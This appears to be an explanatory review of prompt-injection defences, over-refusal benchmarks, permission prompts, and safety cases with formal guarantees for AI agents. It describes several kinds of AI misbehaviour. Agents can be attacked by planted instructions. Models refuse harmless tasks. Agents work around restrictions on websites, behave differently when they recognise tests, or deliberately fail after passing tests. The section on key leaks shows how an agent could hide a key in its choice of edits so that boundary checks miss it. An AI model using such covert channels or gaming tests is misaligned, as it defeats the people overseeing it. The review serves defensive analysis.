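Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little usefulness by following a fixed plan, because a stranger's message should rarely determine which actions it takes. This is compatible with CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn, where the actions needed for every task depend on text from outside sources. A company can estimate how much usefulness its own assistant would lose by counting how many of its users' requests depend on such text.

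### Security and usefulness in one test

The newest comparison, *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, November 2026), added attacks to existing benchmarks of useful work, including AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line. An automated attacker could revise each attempt up to 12 times. The agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the task scores come from runs without an attack. All figures are percentages.

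| Defence | AppWorld attacks that succeeded | AppWorld task score | Terminal-Bench attacks that succeeded | Terminal-Bench task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 82.5 | 44.4 | 82.2 |
| Mark outside text as data | 25.0 | 80.4 | 37.8 | 77.8 |
| Repeat the user's request | 20.8 | 73.6 | 22.2 | 68.9 |
| Delete suspicious passages | 35.4 | 78.0 | 35.6 | 82.2 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 33.7 | 0 | 0 |

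On Terminal-Bench, CaMeL was as safe and as useless as a robot that never leaves its depot. Its record of zero successful attacks on AppWorld is also weak evidence of security, since many runs never reached the planted text. Wang and colleagues ran CaMeL without label-based rules, which could only have blocked more actions. These tests therefore add little to the case for CaMeL's security, which rests mainly on its design.

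Defences between these extremes can look better than they are when tested only against fixed attacks. DRIFT plans first but lets a second check approve departures from the plan. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 37.8 to 0.8 percent, but the task completion rate also fell, from 53 to 30 percent. Against the adaptive attacker on AppWorld, 22.9 percent of attacks succeeded.

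Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions in outside text, which sometimes makes it more useful. In *Heads of Security* (2026), a method called SecAlign raised the share of AgentDojo tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed from 53.7 to 67.0 percent, and the share on AgentDyn from 33.7 to 41.7 percent. Li and colleagues found a far larger gain on AgentDyn, from 10 to 55 percent, so the size of the benefit depends on how researchers set up the agent. Even after this training, about 9 percent of attacks succeeded in Li and colleagues' test.

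Measures of task completion can also miss a less obvious form of overcaution. If a user asks for a summary of an email that says "please send the report by Friday", the summary should mention the request even though the agent shouldn't obey it. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) measured how often models preserve such text as information. In 252 tool-use scenarios, the models avoided obeying planted instructions 94 to 100 percent of the time. Yet Gemini 3 Flash preserved the text in 72.6 percent of cases, and a SecAlign model did so in only 31.7 percent, largely because the SecAlign model filtered it out.

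### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Models can also be overcautious towards their own users. Training a model to refuse harmful requests often makes it refuse harmless ones that resemble them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary programming question that contains the word "kill".

Benchmarks of false refusals consist of such lookalikes, usually with some harmful requests for comparison. XSTest, for instance, has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Another language model typically judges whether each answer is a refusal. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) combines both kinds of error on XSTest into one score:

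error = (250/450) × (share of harmless prompts refused) + (200/450) × (share of harmful prompts answered).

A model that refuses everything scores 56 percent, and one that answers everything scores 44 percent. The formula gives a false refusal the same penalty as a harmful answer, which few developers would accept for requests about weapons.

Tests of false refusals need harmful prompts too, because a model that never refuses anything has no false refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on biology research questions and included 15 prompts that any model should refuse. Eight models refused these prompts at least 95 percent of the time, while three almost never did. Those three models' low refusal rates on legitimate research questions are therefore not evidence of good judgement.

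Recent models refuse few of the prompts in the older benchmarks, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), but harder benchmarks still trigger refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2 percent of prompts, and a separate classifier run by the provider blocked another 17.4 percent. Nearly three quarters of the apparent refusals therefore came from the classifier, and retraining the model would not remove them.

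Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks outright. This count probably includes runs with CaMeL, because the model completed about 67 of the tasks without it. They suspect that the model recognised a well-known security test. If so, it might refuse less in ordinary use.

### Whether safety still costs false refusals

A model can give fewer harmful answers because it recognises harm better or because it refuses more of everything. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates the two with a standard method from psychology. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F the share of harmless ones it refuses, and z the inverse of the standard normal distribution. Then

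d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)).

A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily.

The same calculation works for questions that a model should decline because the documents supplied don't answer them. An unrelated benchmark, also called *RefusalBench* (2025), found that GPT-4o wrongly declined 62.8 percent of the answerable questions and wrongly answered 4.3 percent of the unanswerable ones. For o4-mini, the figures were 17.8 and 21.5 percent. d′ is about 1.4 for GPT-4o and 1.7 for o4-mini, so o4-mini was better at telling the two kinds of question apart as well as less cautious. If its developers lowered its threshold for declining until it wrongly answered only 4.3 percent of the unanswerable questions, then by the same formula it would decline about half of the answerable ones, nearly three times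 its current rate but still less than GPT-4o's.

For any one model, reducing harmful answers increases false refusals, but a better model can reduce both. Newer models are not always better in this respect. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to answer as people from various social groups and found that false refusals fell from one generation of Llama and Qwen to the next but rose in Gemma 2.

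### Correcting an action instead of refusing

Refusing to continue isn't always safe when an agent is partway through a task. Suppose an agent is changing a traveller's flight and has already cancelled the old booking. If a guardrail then blocks the purchase of a new ticket because the price looks suspicious, the traveller has no flight.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, propose guardrails that replace a risky action with a safer one, much as safety filters do for robots. The guardrail uses the AI model's internal representation of the situation and learns, through reinforcement learning, to predict which actions lead towards a failure and to steer away early. In simulated driving and online commerce, the guardrails kept agents away from collisions and bankruptcy without hurting task performance.

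This approach suits failures a designer can define and simulate, such as running out of money. It is harder to apply to prompt injection, where the harm may be a single email that looks like any other. The guardrail is also a learned predictor, so unlike CaMeL's program, it doesn't guarantee anything about text its training didn't cover.

### Asking the user for permission

An agent can also ask its user before doing anything risky. Li and colleagues found that agents often did this when something unexpected came up, then stopped and waited. This lowered the agents' scores, so the researchers told them to finish without asking. The AgentDyn figures therefore don't measure how well an agent would do with a user available to approve the unexpected steps.

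Permission requests protect users only if users read them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and that many commands mean nothing to a non-expert. If an agent asks 50 times a day and one request in 5,000 is harmful, the user sees a harmful request about once every 100 days, after thousands of harmless ones.

Older software offers direct evidence that people stop reading permission requests. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and others found that only 17 percent of Android users paid attention to an app's permission requests when installing it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of permission requests. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. These figures don't prove carelessness, since most requests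 are probably harmless and experienced users may have learned when to trust the agent. The approval rate doesn't show how many of the harmful requests people caught.

One response is for the agent to ask the user for approval less often. Tallam and Miller suggest that the agent read freely, ask for a quick confirmation when untrusted data would change the user's own files, and require stronger approval for irreversible steps such as payments. Labels like CaMeL's could also make each request more informative. The agent could point out that the recipient's address came from a message by someone outside the company, instead of just asking "Send this email?"

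## Worst-case and probabilistic claims in safety cases for AI agents

A company that wants an agent to edit its code has to decide whether the agent is safe enough. It can set out its reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given operating environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

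*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent never reveals a password". Evidence is facts that people can trust, such as test results. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. A record of 30,000 test tasks without a leak supports a claim about next year's tasks only if those tasks resemble the tests, and the argument should include that assumption about the environment. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Without an argument in between, a reader can't see which assumptions the claim depends on.

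A defeater is a fact that would undo a claim. Some, such as a leaked password, show that the claim is false. Others, such as the discovery that none of the test tasks involved a password, only break the argument for it. Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby published in 2021, therefore examines the reasons to believe a safety case's claim, the possible defeaters, and the doubts that remain.

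### One claim in three versions

Suppose an agent can read and edit a company's code, run tests, and message the engineer who assigned the task. Some files contain keys to customers' data. A leak occurs if the agent causes information about a key to reach someone who isn't entitled to it.

| Version | Claim | Assumption about the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | The agent never leaks a key in any environment | None |
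| Interface | The agent never leaks a key if the four listed interfaces are its only channels | The list is complete |
| Probabilistic | The agent leaks a key in fewer than one task in 10,000 | Future tasks resemble the tested ones |

The unrestricted claim needs a proof that covers every environment, including one where an attacker controls the computer and can copy a key as soon as the agent opens the file containing it. A single such environment makes the claim false, however many tests the agent has passed. An agent that never opens a file satisfies the claim trivially. A better design gives the agent dummy keys, so that it can edit and test code without ever holding a real one. But this design still assumes something about the environment, namely that the company has found and replaced every real key in its files.

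The interface claim needs both a proof about the boundary, which is the software that checks every action before it takes effect, and evidence that nothing bypasses that boundary. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes such proofs, which hold whatever the AI model inside the boundary is trying to do. They can't show that nothing bypasses the boundary, because their formal model leaves out timing, hardware and side channels, which are unintended ways for information to escape. That evidence has to come from other work, such as a review of the sandbox and attempts to get data out of it.

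The interface claim fails if any channel is unlisted. For example, a test script that downloads a package can send data out in the address it requests. The edited code can also carry a key out if the company publishes that code. An agent can convey 10 bits by choosing among 1,024 equally good versions of an edit, so 13 edits are enough to convey a 128-bit key. A check at the boundary that searches each edit for the key itself would not detect this.

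Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests limiting such hidden messages by requiring the AI system to prove that its solution is the only correct one. The system can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few programming tasks have a single correct solution, so this rule would block most useful edits. Ammann also proposes a looser rule that limits how much information the choice of solution can convey. Another option is to label everything the agent writes after reading a key as secret, much as CaMeL labels data, but the company could then never publish those edits.

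The interface claim is vacuous if the agent has an unlisted channel, because the claim's condition is then false, which makes the claim true whatever the agent does. It is also vacuous if none of the actions it restricts can occur, for instance because the boundary blocks everything. *Containment Verification* therefore calls for an extra check that each safety property applies to at least one situation the system can reach.

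The probabilistic claim requires about 30,000 independent tasks without a leak, by the 3/n rule, and a reliable way to detect leaks. If the company's detector catches only 80 percent of them, 30,000 tasks without an alarm show only that the rate is below about one in 8,000, and the company needs 37,500 tasks without an alarm to support its claim. The claim fails if an attacker learns how to trigger a leak, or if there is evidence that the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

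A probabilistic claim can also be true but of little use. At 20,000 tasks a day, a rate of one in 10,000 would allow two leaks a day. An agent that refuses every task also passes the test, unless the company counts only completed tasks. If 1 percent of the tasks involve a key, only 300 of the 30,000 tests are relevant, and the agent could still leak a key in up to 1 percent of the tasks where it sees one.

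A safety case can combine the last two versions. If the proof about the boundary is correct, a leak requires an unlisted channel, so the probability of a leak is at most the probability that the list is incomplete. The company can then focus its testing on the list, though it still needs to estimate how often such lists are incomplete.

### Proofs relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of dangerous AI systems should provide quantitative guarantees instead of relying on tests alone. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

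One ranking orders world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no model. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and level 3 is a model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully checked. Level 4 is a model that has been proved to simplify the laws of physics correctly. Level 5 again has no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. One system can use different levels for different parts, such as a stricter model for a sensor than for the people around it.

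People are the hardest part of the environment to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both easy to interpret and highly accurate. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring a proof that covers all of them. This makes the model easy to inspect, but the guarantee depends on which behaviours are listed, so it involves the same trade-off as choosing an uncertainty set in robust control.

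The guarantee also weakens over time if the model is imperfect. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof covering n steps should give confidence of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in 10,000 per step, a 50-step task is safe with a probability of at least 99.5 percent, and a 1,000-step run with a probability of at least 90 percent. A limit of one leak in 10,000 50-step tasks would require the model to be wrong in no more than about two steps in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also propose short periods of operation, monitors that compare the model with what actually happens, and a simpler backup system that can take over.

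### Whether the model can be both adequate and checkable

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because the developer still has to convince people that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Andrew Dickson gives an example from spaceflight in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers verified that the software used to land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain internal faults, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If these figures apply, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50 to 40 percent.

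Dickson also considers a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless, which would have to cover the sequence's effects on the human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A reply to the essay calls this example a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. If a machine makes only sequences on an approved list, the proof doesn't have to cover the human body, but someone still has to decide which sequences to approve.

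Ammann's main answer is that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model may include only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, and a proof that relies on this limit is valid for any temperature below it. Similarly, a company can protect a key by treating every message that leaves the company as public, without having to predict what the recipient will do.

In Ammann's own example of such a simplification, a checker could guarantee that a virus can't infect people by rejecting any sequence whose proteins might help it enter a human cell. Ammann acknowledges that this would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. One critic replied that it was "risible" to claim that such simplifications could be both correct and useful, and another asked what one would look like for human psychology. Ammann does not propose the method for chatbots, because natural language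 is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety, but considers it well suited to electrical grids and supply chains.

The first critic added that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection applies only to a guarantee about the world itself. A guarantee relative to a model can fail when the model is wrong, and a monitor can detect some of those failures.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow for the kind of model a verifier needs, which has to cover every plan the system might choose. To cause harm, a system needs to find only one plan that works and to understand the parts of the world that plan involves. The system's own model might also be a neural network that nobody can check. Their reply that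 every approach to safety rests on assumptions is stronger, because when a model is written down, other people can at least see which assumptions to challenge.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but notes that suitable world models are still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn these models. An agent would improve its predictions from experience while building a simpler, symbolic model for the verifier. The paper cites work measuring the error this simplification introduces, but presents the complete system as a goal for future research.

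### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The best-funded attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a UK government research agency. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, a component that checks a proof before letting an output take effect.

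In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that ARIA cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI systems for this work because general models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside into software tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned round of applications that would have controlled physical systems. The programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, now lists eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and on code that runs on millions of Android devices.

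Ammann now directs the programme, which ends in 2027. In the May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient. Guarantees for physical systems remain largely undemonstrated, though the change doesn't show that they are impossible. The programme has moved first to software, where a world model is easiest to write.

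Ammann expects that as machines do more of the proving, trust in a proof will depend increasingly on its specifications and assumptions, which people have to check. If AI cuts the cost of a proof a hundredfold, the company can verify far more of its boundary, but it is no more likely to have listed every channel.

### Whether capable agents make every deployment the worst case

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that good average performance means little for highly capable AI. People accept a sorting program that is slow on some inputs because those inputs are rare. But a capable AI system searches for whatever serves its objective. Yao argues that if this objective conflicts with human values, the system will seek out the rare cases where safeguards fail, making every deployment the worst case.

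This applies Shlegeris's argument about attackers to the agent itself, so it holds only if the same three conditions are met: the agent has a reason to cause the failure, there is a way to cause it, and the agent can find that way. Greater capability makes only the third more likely. If nothing in the agent's objective or instructions favours leaking a key, being better at finding leaks doesn't make it leak more, though an attacker could plant an instruction to leak the key. Greater skill also can't create a channel that doesn't exist.

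The argument shows that test results are weak evidence if the agent may have a harmful objective, because such an agent could behave well in tests and fail deliberately later. It doesn't establish that every deployment is the worst case, but a company that can't rule out a harmful objective has good reason to prefer the interface claim to the probabilistic one, and to search for unlisted channels as a skilled attacker would.

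Yao uses the argument to defend a result about how hard it is to verify safety. For any logical formula, one can build a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when that input makes the formula true. The policy is safe on every input only if the formula is always true, and deciding that is coNP-complete. So unless P equals NP, no method can quickly check every policy.

But the hardness result concerns the worst system that a developer might try to verify, whereas a harmful agent may search for the worst input to a given system. Instead of verifying arbitrary systems, developers can write a short boundary program that is easy to check and refuse any change that comes without a proof.

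The result also applies only when the permitted failure rate is below 2⁻ᵐ, which is about one in a billion for 30 variables. Random tests can support a much looser limit, such as one in 10,000, whether or not the formula is hard. Yao replies that dangerous systems need rates as low as one in a billion, and that even this may not be enough. At that rate, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would still fail about every 12 days. This is a good reason not to rely on testing alone for such systems, but it doesn't rule out designing one that is easy to verify.

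Yao also warns that a check could take longer than the age of the universe. This doesn't follow from coNP-completeness alone, which doesn't imply that a check takes exponential time. Such an estimate needs a separate assumption about how fast the best algorithms can be.

Another of Yao's theorems has a gap in its proof. The theorem states that robustly safe neural networks have measure zero, which means that a randomly chosen network would almost never be robustly safe. The proof relies on the fact that some change to a network's parameters would always make it unsafe. But a network that is safe by some margin stays safe under every sufficiently small change, so the networks in a region around it are also safe, and that region has positive measure.

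*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed, sound verification system has a complexity threshold above which it can't certify cases that comply with the policy, however long it runs. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. The paper favours designs in which a system supplies a proof with each output. The result gives the company another reason to keep the boundary program short.

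### Assumptions that change after approval

Lee and colleagues explain why safety cases for AI rely more on statistics than those for older machines do. Engineers build an aircraft control system to a precise specification, and the same inputs produce the same outputs. Once they have verified the system, the safety argument stays largely valid until the design changes. AI developers, by contrast, discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and the supplier may update the model in ways the customer doesn't control. After such an update, the company's 30,000 successful tasks are evidence about a model it no longer uses.

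Many AI safety cases also compare the system with whatever it replaces, which may never have passed a safety assessment. Suppose the company's engineers leak a key in one task in 5,000 and the agent in one in 10,000. The agent leaks keys half as often per task, but if it is so cheap that the company runs 20 times as many tasks, total leaks rise tenfold. A comparison therefore needs both a failure rate and an assumption about how much people will use the system.

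Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for frontier AI are often argued only at deployment, when developers call a system safe because their tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe mainly because engineers reduced risks at every stage of design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of the safety argument. Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case made only at deployment can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision. For the code-editing agent, their approach would include early decisions such as whether to store keys beside the code.

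*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to identify each assumption that is useful but not strictly true, and to show that it is "true enough" for the decision. The list of interfaces is such a simplification because it omits the time the agent takes to answer, which also reveals a little information. Suppose timing reveals at most one bit per task. If the company replaces a 128-bit key every 40 tasks, at least 88 bits remain unknown, far too many to guess, so the company can safely ignore timing. Ignoring it would be dangerous if the key never changed.

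Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The exercise raised questions about how long it takes to respond after detecting a problem, whether the AI becomes more capable during the period the claim covers, and what happens to code already in shipped products. They also found that frontier developers don't publish safety cases for their models that customers could build on, so the company would have to justify its assumptions about the model with its own evidence. They devised tests of whether the people who approve a system understand its safety case, but have not yet run them.

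### Usefulness as part of the safety argument

People may bypass or switch off a system that refuses too much. Suppose a strict boundary prevents every leak but blocks so many harmless edits that engineers give 10 percent of their tasks to an unprotected agent, which leaks a key in one task in 1,000. Across all tasks, the leak rate is one in 10,000. A looser boundary with a rate of one in 50,000 would be five times safer if everyone used it. In general, the looser boundary is safer when

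l < b × r,

where l is its leak rate, b the share of tasks that bypass the strict boundary, and r the leak rate of the unprotected agent.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise a similar problem for companies. They call the cost of a safety measure a safety tax and warn that a high tax encourages developers to cut corners. They expect proofs to lower the tax in the long run, because developers could reuse specifications and verification tools for each new system. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that heavily restricted AI can compete, because if a company offers a system that only answers questions, somebody will ask it what to do next and connect the answers to a robot.

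The opposing view is that usefulness can become an excuse for weak guarantees. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that computer scientists have preferred "sloppy" design for decades, and he blances this preference for today's insecure infrastructure. Strong guarantees also don't always make a system useless. In an earlier US military research programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

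Instead of loosening the boundary, the company in the example can reduce b by denying the unprotected agent access to company code. A safety case that uses bypassing to justify a weaker boundary should therefore include a measurement of b and an explanation of why the company can't lower it. It should also include the number of harmless tasks the agent completes, because a claim about leaks alone can't show that engineers are about to look for another tool.

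A developer may also give up some usefulness to remove a risk. Suppose an AI company tests its agents on live websites and finds that they sometimes work around a restriction instead of stopping. It could keep measuring how often this happens, or it could disconnect all its tests from the internet.

Disconnecting the tests from the internet would replace a claim about how often the agents misbehave on real websites with a claim about their interfaces. If the disconnection is complete, an agent under test can't submit a form to a real website, whatever it tries to do. But the company could no longer observe in these tests how its agents behave on the live internet, where customers will use them. Simulated websites may lack the obstacles that led the agents to work around restrictions, and an agent may recognise that they are simulated. The tests would therefore be safer but provide weaker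 evidence for a later probabilistic claim about the released agent. Disconnecting them would also do nothing about agents that the company's own staff use outside the tests.
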